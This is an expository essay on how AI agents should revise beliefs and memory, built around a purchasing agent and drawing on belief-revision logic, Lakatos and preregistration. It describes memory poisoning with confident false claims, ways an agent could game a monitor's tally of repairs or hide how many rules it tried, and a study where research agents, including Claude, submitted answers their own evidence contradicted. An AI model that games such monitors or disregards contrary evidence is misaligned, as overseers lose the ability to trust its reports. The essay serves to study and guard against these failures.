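The agent that revises minimally will switch between "north only" and "south only" for as long as parcels keep arriving from both. Each change is the smallest that fits the latest parcel, but the agent never combines what it has seen. A different initial ranking doesn't help. If "both" starts at least as high as "north only", the agent can't settle on "north only" when that is true, because every northern parcel also fits "both".

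Baltag and colleagues proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision can each solve every learnable problem under these conditions:

- The possible worlds and possible observations are finite in number or can be listed one by one, and no two worlds make exactly the same observations true.
- Every observation is true, and every truth that the agent could observe eventually appears.
- The agent starts with a suitable ranking of the worlds.

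For some problems, a suitable ranking has no most plausible world. Suppose the agent learns only upper limits on supplier A's delivery time, such as "at most nine days", and must find the lowest limit that holds. It has to start by ranking each time as more plausible than any shorter one, with no longest time. If it started with four days as the most plausible time and the true limit was six, every report would also fit four, and it would have no reason to change its estimate.

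If the agent can also observe negations, such as "supplier A doesn't use its southern warehouse", an ordinary ranking with a most plausible world is enough for both methods. Minimal revision does better here too. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) proves that with finitely many worlds and observable negations, minimal revision can solve every such problem if the agent starts by treating all worlds as equally plausible. More generally, it can learn whenever each world has a finite set of observations that would single it out. With infinitely many worlds, there are still learnable problems it can't solve. Baltag and colleagues gave a four-world example meant to show that it fails even when negations are observable, but the observations in the example don't include the required negations.

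False data change the ranking of the methods. Lexicographic revision can still solve every learnable problem if negations are observable, the stream contains only finitely many errors, and a later observation corrects each one. This is because a correction leaves the agent exactly where it would have been without the error. Conditioning can't, because at the first error it removes the actual world from the possibilities the agent considers and can't restore it. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) describes a similar fault in what the philosopher Hans Rott calls radical revision, which accepts new information with "maximal, irremediable entrenchment".

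Minimal revision fails here even with finitely many worlds. In an example adapted from Baccini and colleagues, supplier A is fast and cheap, and the agent starts with no view on either point. It receives the reports "expensive", "slow", "fast" and "cheap", in that order, and the last two correct the first two. The agent then believes that supplier A is cheap but no longer has a view on its speed, and it never regains one if every later report is about price.

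The size of an edit is therefore a poor sign of learning. Compliance with the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates doesn't distinguish learning from drift either, since minimal and lexicographic revision both comply. Like the Bayesian convergence theorems, these results set no limit on how long learning takes and assume that evidence keeps arriving. They also require somebody to correct the agent's record of the misaddressed parcel.

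### A memory store with proofs

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies belief revision to a working memory system called Kumiho. Kumiho never overwrites an entry. A revision creates a new version, links it to the one it supersedes, and moves the tag for the current version to it. The agent's belief base consists of the contents of the tagged versions. Superseded versions stay in the store for people to inspect, but ordinary searches don't return them.

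Park proves that these operations satisfy Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality in forms suited to belief bases, along with two of Hansson's postulates against needless loss of beliefs. Kumiho violates Recovery by design, and whether it satisfies the two supplementary postulates remains open. It also passed all 49 of Park's automated compliance scenarios.

The proofs apply to simple statements with a subject, a field and a value, such as "supplier A; delivery time; three days". They assume that these statements are logically independent, so no two can contradict each other. If the agent records "three days" under the title "supplier A" and "five days" under "shipping times", the store is still consistent in the formal model. The language model has to detect the conflict and pick the right entry to revise. It also translates ordinary language into entries, and Park acknowledges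 that it may record the same belief in different ways.

The proofs also don't prevent lossy rewriting. By default, a new version replaces the whole entry, so the model must copy over whatever hasn't changed. If it revises "three days, except in December" to "five days", the exception disappears from its active memory. Contraction can also leave a way to infer the withdrawn belief. An agent that withdraws "reorder at five units" may still have "delivery takes three days" and "if delivery takes three days, reorder at five units" in separate entries, from which it can infer the rule again. Kumiho can list conclusions that may need another look, as Doyle's system did, but only by tracing dependencies the agent has recorded. The guarantees cover how the store handles an edit, but they don't establish whether the model had good reason to make it.

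### Updating, preserving and ignoring

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one task, a model must find a hidden rule about triples of numbers. Suppose the candidates are "the numbers rise", "the sum exceeds 10" and "the range is at most 5". If the model learns that 1, 2, 3 fits the rule, it should eliminate the second candidate. If the model is later told that 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit after all, it should restore that candidate and eliminate the other two. In the other task, a model diagnoses faults in an electrical circuit from instrument readings. Software computes the correct set of candidates after every turn.

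The benchmark measures whether a model keeps its answer when new evidence is redundant, updates it after a correction, and ignores irrelevant remarks. The table gives failure rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Each test ran three times and counted as a failure if any run failed, so single-run rates would be lower.

| Task and version of the model | Failed to preserve | Failed to update | Failed to ignore |
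|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, original model | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Rules, told how to track its beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Rules, trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Circuits, original model | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Circuits, told how to track its beliefs | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Circuits, trained on rules | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |

Instructions helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Training that rewarded the model for matching the correct set of candidates helped much more, and the benefit carried over to the other task. It also made the model better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training examples contained none. The original models failed more often when there was more redundant evidence or a longer gap between an error and its correction. Remarks that appealed to authority misled them most.

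Larger models also made mistakes. In a pilot with 135 rule problems containing irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates ranging from 20.0% to 46.7%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

Like BeliefShift, BeliefTrack relies on its designers to define what counts as evidence. In the shop, a remark from the owner might be idle frustration or news about a supplier. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

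### Refusing an input

AGM's main limit as a test of learning is the Success postulate, which makes the agent accept any claim it receives. If a rival supplier emails that supplier A has fallen behind, an AGM agent believes it. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, also points out that the revised beliefs include the claim but not the fact that somebody reported it. The agent's beliefs then contain no record of why it should trust the claim.

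Logicians have responded with non-prioritized revision, in which the agent doesn't automatically accept new information. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs only if the claim has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it would displace. Credibility-limited revision specifies in advance which claims are credible, and any other claim leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a claim. Told that "supplier A has been late every week since March", it might accept only that supplier A has been late at least once.

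Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. This suits permissions. If "orders over $500 need the owner's approval" is in the core, an email from a supplier can't remove it. But if the agent puts "supplier A takes three days" in the core, delivery logs can't correct it even when it is wrong, and entrenchment becomes a fault. Someone still has to decide which claims to protect and which sources to believe.

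In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested how much the trustworthiness of sources matters. Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. On three ordinary conversations from a standard benchmark, Nous did no better than always keeping the latest value, because the conversations contained few unreliable contradictions. On a test built around contradictory and outdated claims, Nous weighted each claim by its estimated reliability and scored 100. Keeping the latest value scored 67, and a language model reading the raw records scored 90.

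Nous estimated a claim's reliability from wording such as "I think" or "definitely", which an attacker can exploit. A false claim in confident language received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each claim's reliability according to how trustworthy its source was. With the cap, flooding the system with false claims never changed the stored fact, whereas it always did in simpler systems. The defence works only if the system also tracks where claims go after they enter memory. Otherwise, a stranger's claim can pass into the agent's own summary and then be treated as coming from a trusted source. Singh describes this tracking but did not build it.

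## When does repairing a failed assumption count against the agent?

The purchasing agent's notes say "supplier A delivers within three days", but a parcel takes five. The agent can rewrite the note, or keep it and add "late because of the holiday". Either response is logically possible, because a failed prediction shows only that one of the assumptions behind it is false, not which one.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge of the world in 1951, so it is now called the Duhem-Quine problem. Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories, accepted it too. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (Duerr and Wolf, 2023) points out that he treated every refutation as a provisional guess about where the error lies, although critics often read him as holding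 that one failed prediction is enough to reject a theory.

A repair that shifts the blame may therefore be correct, and an agent that rewrote its notes after every late parcel would judge suppliers poorly. Deciding when such repairs stop being reasonable is harder. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of repairs by what it predicts.

### A hard core and a protective belt

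Lakatos called a series of theories that share the same central claims a research programme. Its supporters decide not to give up these claims, the hard core, when a prediction fails. Instead, they revise the other assumptions behind the prediction, which form a protective belt. For example, astronomers can't predict where a planet will appear in the sky from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone. They also need assumptions about the positions and masses of the bodies around it.

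In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines a planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian astronomer keeps the law of gravitation and proposes that a small, unknown planet is pulling the first one off course. The astronomer calculates where the small planet should be and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If the search fails, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet and sends up a satellite to find the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer questions the satellite's instruments.

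The astronomer has now protected the core three times, but each repair led to a test that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 in much this way, after calculating the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

Lakatos required every new version of a theory to predict something its predecessor didn't, and some of these predictions to come true from time to time. A research programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

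The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts Lakatos's favorite examples. Edmond Halley observed part of a comet's path, used Newton's theory to work out the rest, and predicted the comet's return, which came in 1758, after his death. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure afterwards, for instance by attributing rising living standards to imperialism. In Lakatos's judgment, these explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

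The purchasing agent can protect its note in either way. Suppose it explains one late parcel with "late because of the holiday" and the next with "late because of rain". Each repair accounts for a single parcel and leaves the agent's other expectations unchanged. These repairs are ad hoc, meaning they accommodate a failed prediction but yield no new testable one. By continuing to make them, the agent can keep its note however many parcels arrive late.

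Now suppose the agent notices that it placed both orders late in the day, and writes "orders placed after 3 pm arrive a day later". This also protects the note, but it gives the agent a new expectation that next week's 4 pm orders will take a day longer than its 10 am orders. If supplier A has become slower, the morning orders will be late too, so next week's deliveries can help decide between the two explanations.

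The wording of a repair matters more here than the cause it names. "Rain delays this carrier by a day" predicts a one-day delay the next time it rains. Even an excuse that only blames the rain can be checked against past records, since the agent can look up whether it rained and whether the carrier reported delays.

People also use "ad hoc" for other faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar applied the term to repairs with no new consequences, those whose new consequences nobody has yet confirmed, and those that clash with the programme's guiding ideas. The 3 pm rule is unconfirmed on the day the agent writes it, but a week of deliveries can confirm it.

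A clash with other knowledge is harder to fix. Chemists once believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. When some materials turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Duerr and Wolf make a similar complaint about MOND, a theory that changes the law of gravity so that astronomers needn't assume dark matter exists. They grant that MOND predicts the motions of galaxies very well, but judge it severely ad hoc because it fits badly with the rest of physics. In the shop, a rule that orders placed on even-numbered dates arrive late might hold for several weeks by luck. A 3 pm cutoff deserves more initial trust because many carriers collect parcels once a day.

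### What makes a prediction new?

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if nobody yet knew the fact and no rival theory predicted it. Mercury's orbit was a problem for this definition. The orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory couldn't account for all of the rotation. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the remainder in 1915. Most scientists regarded this as a major success, but by Lakatos's definition it earned no credit because the fact was already known.

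Zahar proposed that a known fact can count as new if the scientist didn't design the core of the theory to explain it. Einstein designed general relativity to solve other problems, so the anomaly in Mercury's orbit counts as new. In *The paradox of predictivism*, Barnes adopts a similar definition, in which a theory "accommodates" the evidence it was built to fit and "predicts" any other evidence it entails.

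This amendment is useful for an agent with a long delivery log. If it formed the 3 pm rule from last month's parcels alone, it can test the rule on the eleven months before that. Critics object that Zahar's definition makes a theory's standing depend on what its inventor was thinking. This is less of a problem for an agent, because the transcript shows which records were in its context when it wrote the rule. The monitor would still have to check that the context didn't also include a summary of the older months.

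John Worrall, another of Lakatos's colleagues, asks what evidence a theory needed, regardless of what its inventor used. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of each color. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. According to Worrall, that pattern supports the calculated wavelength only if we assume that light is a wave, and it doesn't support the wave theory itself. A further experiment that fits the calculated wavelength supports both.

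In the shop example, "there is a daily cutoff" doesn't specify the hour, so the agent used last month's parcels to set it at 3 pm. On Worrall's view, those parcels support 3 pm only on the assumption that a cutoff exists. Parcels the agent didn't use to set the hour, such as next week's or last year's, can support the existence of the cutoff.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo shows that evidence can strongly support a claim built to fit it. If a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores, the scores are excellent evidence for that average. Mayo's test is whether the claim would probably have failed to fit the evidence if it were false. Suppose three of last month's ten parcels arrived late, and they were the three the agent ordered latest in the day. If the time of day made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. So if the agent looked only at the time of day, last month's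 parcels are good evidence for a cutoff time for orders. But if it searched 20 unrelated features, such as weight and price, for one where the late parcels ranked as the top three or the bottom three, it had a 29% chance of finding one by luck. A monitor that sees only the finished rule can't tell how many features the agent tried.

A monitor may also care more about how reliably the agent forms its rules than about any one rule. Patrick Maher illustrates this with two people who state the same sequence of 100 coin tosses. One has already seen the first 99. The other predicts the sequence before any toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's call for the last toss much more, because the run of successes suggests a reliable method. Worrall replies, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which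 the order of theory and evidence matters. Even if Worrall is right, recording predictions in advance has a practical advantage, because it shows that the agent didn't build its rule around the delivery it was predicting.

### Earning the right to a defense

Lakatos judged a repair by what it predicts, and the psychologist Paul Meehl added a condition on the theory's track record. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of reading notes on Meehl's 1990 paper of that name, summarizes his view that a theory is worth saving if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Scientists may then change claims outside the theory's core, using the core as a guide.

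If the agent has used its note about supplier A to correctly predict the arrival day of forty parcels, some patience with the note is justified when the next parcel is late. That patience isn't justified if the agent wrote the note yesterday after a single delivery, or if the note's only correct predictions were safe ones, such as that parcels would arrive within a month.

### How much blame does each assumption deserve?

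The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that Bayes' rule can determine how much a failed prediction should lower the credence in each assumption behind it. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.90 in its core assumption, that supplier A delivers within three days when nothing holds up the parcel, and 0.60 in its auxiliary assumption, that nothing held up this parcel. The two assumptions are independent. If both are true, the parcel can't be late, and otherwise it is late with probability 0.5. The table shows how the agent's credences should change when the parcel is late.

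| Core | Auxiliary | Credence before | Probability of a late parcel | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The probability of the core assumption falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The agent should now be 87% confident that something held up the parcel, so it is right to blame the auxiliary assumption and keep the core one.

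If two more parcels arrive late and the agent starts each time with a fresh auxiliary at 0.60, the core's probability falls to 0.59 and then to 0.37. Each failure multiplies the odds on the core by 0.4, the probability that the auxiliary is false. Over all three failures, the odds go from 9 to 3.6, then 1.44, then 0.58.

After each of the three delays, the agent can conclude that something probably held up that parcel, with probabilities of 87%, 75% and 62%. A monitor that judged each excuse by itself might accept all three, even though by the third delay the core assumption is more likely false than true.

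If the agent checks the carrier's records after the first delay and finds that the holiday did hold up the parcel, its credence in the core should return to 0.90. If it finds that nothing held up the parcel, the core must be false. If it doesn't check, its credence should stay at 0.78. An agent that writes "late because of the holiday" and keeps its credence at 0.90 without checking is treating an untested excuse as confirmed.

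Successful predictions raise the odds on the core again after a failure, and risky ones raise them more. With a fresh auxiliary at 0.60, a parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 if the core is true and 0.5 if it is false, so an on-time arrival multiplies the odds on the core by 1.6. About two such arrivals make up for one failure. If the agent instead predicts something more exact, such as the hour of arrival, the prediction might have only a 0.1 chance of success unless both assumptions are right. Success then has probability 0.64 if the core is true and 0.1 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 6.4, enough to make up for two failures. This supports Meehl's emphasis on precise and unexpected predictions.

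All these results depend on the credence in the auxiliary. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.60, a single failure would lower the credence in the core to 0.31. If it were 0.10, the credence in the core would still be 0.87 after three failures. An agent could therefore protect its core by claiming, after each failure, that it had never been confident about the carrier. But when the credence in the auxiliary is 0.10, an on-time parcel multiplies the odds on the core by only 1.1, so the agent can't consistently treat late parcels as uninformative and on-time parcels as strong support. A monitor can check for that asymmetry if the agent records its credence in the auxiliary before each delivery.

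### Why not wait a bit longer?

Lakatos had historical reasons for setting no limit on how long supporters may keep repairing a core while they wait for success. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights weren't, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation, and a bold repair by William Crookes in the 1880s failed too. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms that behave identically in every chemical reaction can still differ physically. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5, for example, is the average of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

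Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, replied that a criterion with no time limit forbids nothing. Supporters of a programme that has been called degenerating can always ask "why not wait a bit longer?", as Branahl (2024) quotes him in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*. He argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes abandon one that would have recovered, but if they needn't, calling a programme degenerating makes no difference to what anyone does.

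One such verdict from Lakatos's own circle turned out to be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen sharply between generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain that rise, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

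Lakatos answered that philosophers should appraise research programmes but not tell scientists which ones to work on. He thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos finds no developed reply to the dilemma in his surviving letters and calls it an open problem.

Branahl suggests that the difficulty comes partly from having only two categories. Branahl calls a programme stagnant when it lacks new results because outside circumstances prevent anyone from testing it. This verdict is neutral and gives no reason to drop the programme. String theory, an attempt to unify the forces of physics, is a natural candidate. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, describe a field that had produced no new testable predictions in decades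 and whose members disagreed with critics about whether that was a reason to stop.

The agent's note would count as stagnating if supplier A closed for a month and no parcels could arrive. It wouldn't count if the agent had stopped ordering from supplier A because of the note, since the agent could place a trial order. Branahl restricts stagnation to obstacles outside the researchers' control. Without this restriction, an agent could protect any assumption by avoiding the evidence.

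Feyerabend's dilemma is less severe for a shop than for science. Parcels arrive every week, so evidence comes quickly, and the owner can estimate what a wrong assumption costs. The owner also doesn't have to choose between trusting the note and deleting it. As the agent grows less confident in the note, it can send urgent orders to supplier B and keep ordering less urgent goods from supplier A, which preserves the chance of a recovery. Lakatos's demand for honesty also carries over easily. The entry on supplier A should list its failed predictions and the excuses for them. If a clean-up pass shortens the entry to "three days, holidays excepted", it removes what a later session needs to judge it.

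### What research agents do with contrary evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of research agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a sample. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

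To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers selected 626 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in each one as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and linked the steps that depended on one another. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence but didn't use it. In 26%, evidence against a hypothesis led the agent to revise it. The table gives the percentage of transcripts with each pattern.

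| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected evidence and didn't use it | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Revised a hypothesis and never tested the new version | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Kept a hypothesis and adjusted the tests | 13 | 17 | 4 |

In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected it was a particular isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted that compound as its final answer, arguing that simulations can contain errors. Blaming the simulator is a legitimate kind of repair, but Claude offered no independent evidence that the simulator was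 wrong about this signal.

The 68% is the share of transcripts in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude made the most tool calls and so had the most chances to leave a result unused, which may be why it has the highest rate of ignored evidence as well as the highest rate of revision. The rate of ignored evidence was also higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%), and an agent following a procedure may collect routine output that has no bearing on any belief. The 26% needs similar care, because some agents may never have met evidence against their hypothesis. The unresolved contradictions are more clearly failures.

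The labeling method may have inflated the rate of ignored evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under study, labeled the transcripts and was told to omit a link between two steps when it was uncertain. Evidence counts as unused when it has no link to a later step, so every link Claude missed made an agent look worse. Three experts reviewed 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels, but this is better evidence that the links Claude drew are correct than that it left none out.

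The study tests how agents habitually reason within one task, not how they maintain memory. Each task started afresh, and the agent had 20 to 40 model calls to finish it. The models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, so current agents may do better.

Repairs are hard to judge from their form. Ríos-García and colleagues classify keeping a hypothesis while adjusting the tests as a productive pattern and also as a breakdown, where they compare it to ad hoc rescue. Both descriptions can be right. Lakatos's astronomer keeps the law of gravitation and builds a bigger telescope, while someone with a false theory may keep changing the experiment until it gives the answer they want, and the transcripts of both could have the same steps and links.

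### Counting repairs and confirmed predictions

A monitor could count, for each of the agent's notes, the failed predictions, the repairs to the note or its auxiliary assumptions, the new predictions those repairs yielded, and how many of those new predictions came true. If the note on supplier A had four repairs and no confirmed new predictions, that would be a good reason to look at it closely. These counts wouldn't require access to the agent's credences, and they would reveal a series of excuses that looked reasonable one at a time.

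An agent could easily game the tally if every prediction counted equally. It could add safe predictions, such as "the next parcel will come in a box". It could also attach an unrelated prediction to an excuse, as in "late because of the holiday, and the carrier will raise its prices on Monday". A price rise would confirm the prediction without supporting the excuse. The monitor therefore has to judge how surprising each prediction was and whether it depends on the repair.

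An agent would have no repairs counted against it if it dropped every assumption at the first difficulty, or if its notes were too vague to be proved wrong. Meehl (1978) complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that theories in the softer areas of psychology tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and fade away as people lose interest. A note like "Supplier A is sometimes slow" could likewise stay in the agent's file for months and then be deleted in a clean-up without ever being tested.

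A good tally can't justify a note about permissions, since only the owner can grant permission. A bad tally doesn't prove that an assumption is false either, as the example of Prout's hypothesis shows. How much a given tally should worry an owner is an empirical question. For the equivalent question about science, Meehl's *Cliometric Metatheory* argued for an actuarial approach, based on statistics from the history of science. A developer could do the same with agents by collecting thousands of repaired notes, waiting until later records showed which core assumptions were correct, and measuring how well the tallies had predicted this. Until somebody does, developers will have no better grounds for setting a monitor to raise the alarm at three repairs than at five.

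## How much does committing to predictions in advance help?

An agent that repairs a failed assumption can fit the repair to whatever has just happened. Scientists can make the same mistake with their hypotheses, and many now guard against it through preregistration, which means publicly recording their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. An agent can similarly record what it expects before each delivery.

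Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts how preregistration spread from clinical trials to psychology after many published findings could not be replicated. In 2015 a large project repeated a set of published psychology experiments, 97% of which had reported a statistically significant result (one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect). Only 36% of the repetitions found one.

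### What preregistration guards against

Researchers sometimes form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as a prediction. The purchasing agent does this if it writes "slow in December, as expected" after a late parcel when it had not expected a delay. Researchers may also try several analyses and report the one that works, much as an agent could switch from counting days since dispatch to counting days since the order. A subtler fault is optional stopping, in which researchers check the data as they arrive and stop when the result looks good. An agent does this if it compares two suppliers and ends the trial as soon as its favorite is ahead.

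These habits produce false findings even if each test is sound. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, gives the example of a researcher who runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the one that succeeds. If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one test succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

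Mayo's test for claims built to fit the evidence also explains why these habits do harm. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo defines the severity of a test as the probability that a false claim would have failed it. Suppose five parcels in a row from supplier A arrive within three days. A supplier that is punctual half the time would do this only 3% of the time, so the agent has ruled out such a supplier with a severity of 0.97. A supplier that is punctual 80% of the time would do it 33% of the time, so the severity against that possibility is only 0.67.

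A claim formed after seeing the data can still pass a severe test, as with the teacher's class average. If an agent compares a late parcel's label with the customer's address and finds the wrong street number, it has good evidence of the error without having predicted it. Good evidence therefore doesn't require preregistration, though preregistration helps other people judge how severe a test was when they can't see everything the researcher tried.

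### Evidence from psychology

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have fewer false positives, less selective publication of successes, or both. But researchers were not randomly assigned to a format. They may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would lower the success rate even if the format changed nothing about how they work.

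The format also combines an advance plan with a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Studies of ordinary preregistration, which carries no such promise, have found smaller differences or none. For an agent, the equivalent of the promise is a guarantee that failed predictions stay on record. The psychology figures are no reason to expect much benefit from committing to predictions if the agent can delete the ones that fail.

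### Does it lead to better theories?

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* that how much a test reveals depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that registering a poor model doesn't improve it. Suppose the agent tests "supplier A delivers within three days" by predicting that the supplier will confirm each order within an hour. It could register a hundred such predictions and see them all come true without learning much about deliveries.

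Daniel Lakens, a leading advocate of preregistration, replies that it was never meant to improve theories. In a passage that Mayo quotes in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Lakens and colleagues claim only that it helps researchers evaluate how severe a test was. They therefore accept the main point of the objection. A log of predictions won't give an agent better ideas about why parcels are late, though it can stop the agent from giving itself credit for bad ones.

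Critics also argue that registering predictions is pointless when a strong theory already makes them clear. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), a conference talk, replies that few people have the skill and time to establish that a theory is strong. A shop owner reading an agent's notes has the same problem, but can check a dated prediction much more quickly than the reasoning behind it.

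Rubin raises a deeper disagreement about what severity is. Karl Popper measured a test's severity by how many times more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. That ratio is the same whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the results, and however many other hypotheses the researcher tried. Popper relied on other scientists, with different biases, to criticise weak claims. This defence has some force in science, but a purchasing agent has no rivals trying to refute its notes. If the owner is the only critic and rarely reads them, how the agent arrived at a claim matters more.

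### A log the agent can't edit

Before each order, the agent writes an entry to a log that it can read and add to but not change. The software around the agent records the time. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption tested | Supplier A delivers at least 90% of parcels within three days. |
| Prediction | This parcel will arrive by Thursday: 90% likely, or 50% if supplier A has become unreliable. |
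| Other assumptions | The address is correct, and the carrier is running normally. |
| How to count | From dispatch to the carrier's delivery scan. A parcel with no scan after ten days counts as late. |
| Result that triggers revision | The running total of evidence against the assumption reaches 20. |

The agent then places the order. When the parcel arrives or fails to arrive, the software fetches the carrier's record, compares it with the prediction and appends the result. If the result meets the condition in the last row, the agent revises its note on supplier A and cites the entries that led to the change. Otherwise, it leaves the note unchanged.

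The agent's ordinary notes are a poor place to record predictions. If a clean-up pass changes "by Thursday" to "later this week", the agent won't be able to tell in later sessions that an outcome on Friday missed the prediction.

Committing in advance to a rule for counting outcomes matters as much as committing to the prediction. An agent that can decide afterwards whether a parcel with missing tracking data was late can still protect its assumption. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) includes the same precaution in its template for researchers, who must define an invalid answer and decide in advance how to handle one.

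### Researchers who commit in advance when they study models

Most of the recent proposals to combine preregistration with AI concern human researchers, not an agent's own predictions. Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants. Running another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily search for a version that gives the result they want. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on whether an arbitrary number pulls a model's estimates toward it, varying the model, the prompt and other choices to produce 2,430 versions. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative.

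When researchers use a language model to label data, ordinary preregistration can't stop them from secretly trying out prompts before they register the plan, because the model is already available. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the analysis, then run it on the next suitable model to be released. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

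They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, and the correct share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and they should have picked the second day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a "hack" when the false effect reached three percentage points.

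A combination that produced a hack on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. In the part of the study that the team preregistered, six of seven hacks did not carry over. Waiting for better models wouldn't have been enough, since four of the six models released after the registration date still allowed at least one hack.

Advance commitment is a good defence against chance, but the diary result provides little evidence that it works against a prompt that truly biases models. In the team's published results for that task, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%) crossed the threshold, and 12 of those 44 (27%) crossed it again on the next model. Crossing it once therefore gave almost no information about the next model, which suggests that most of these hacks were chance fluctuations in samples of 100. In the review task, about 12%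 of all combinations crossed the threshold, while 26% of earlier hacks did so again, so some prompts did have a lasting effect.

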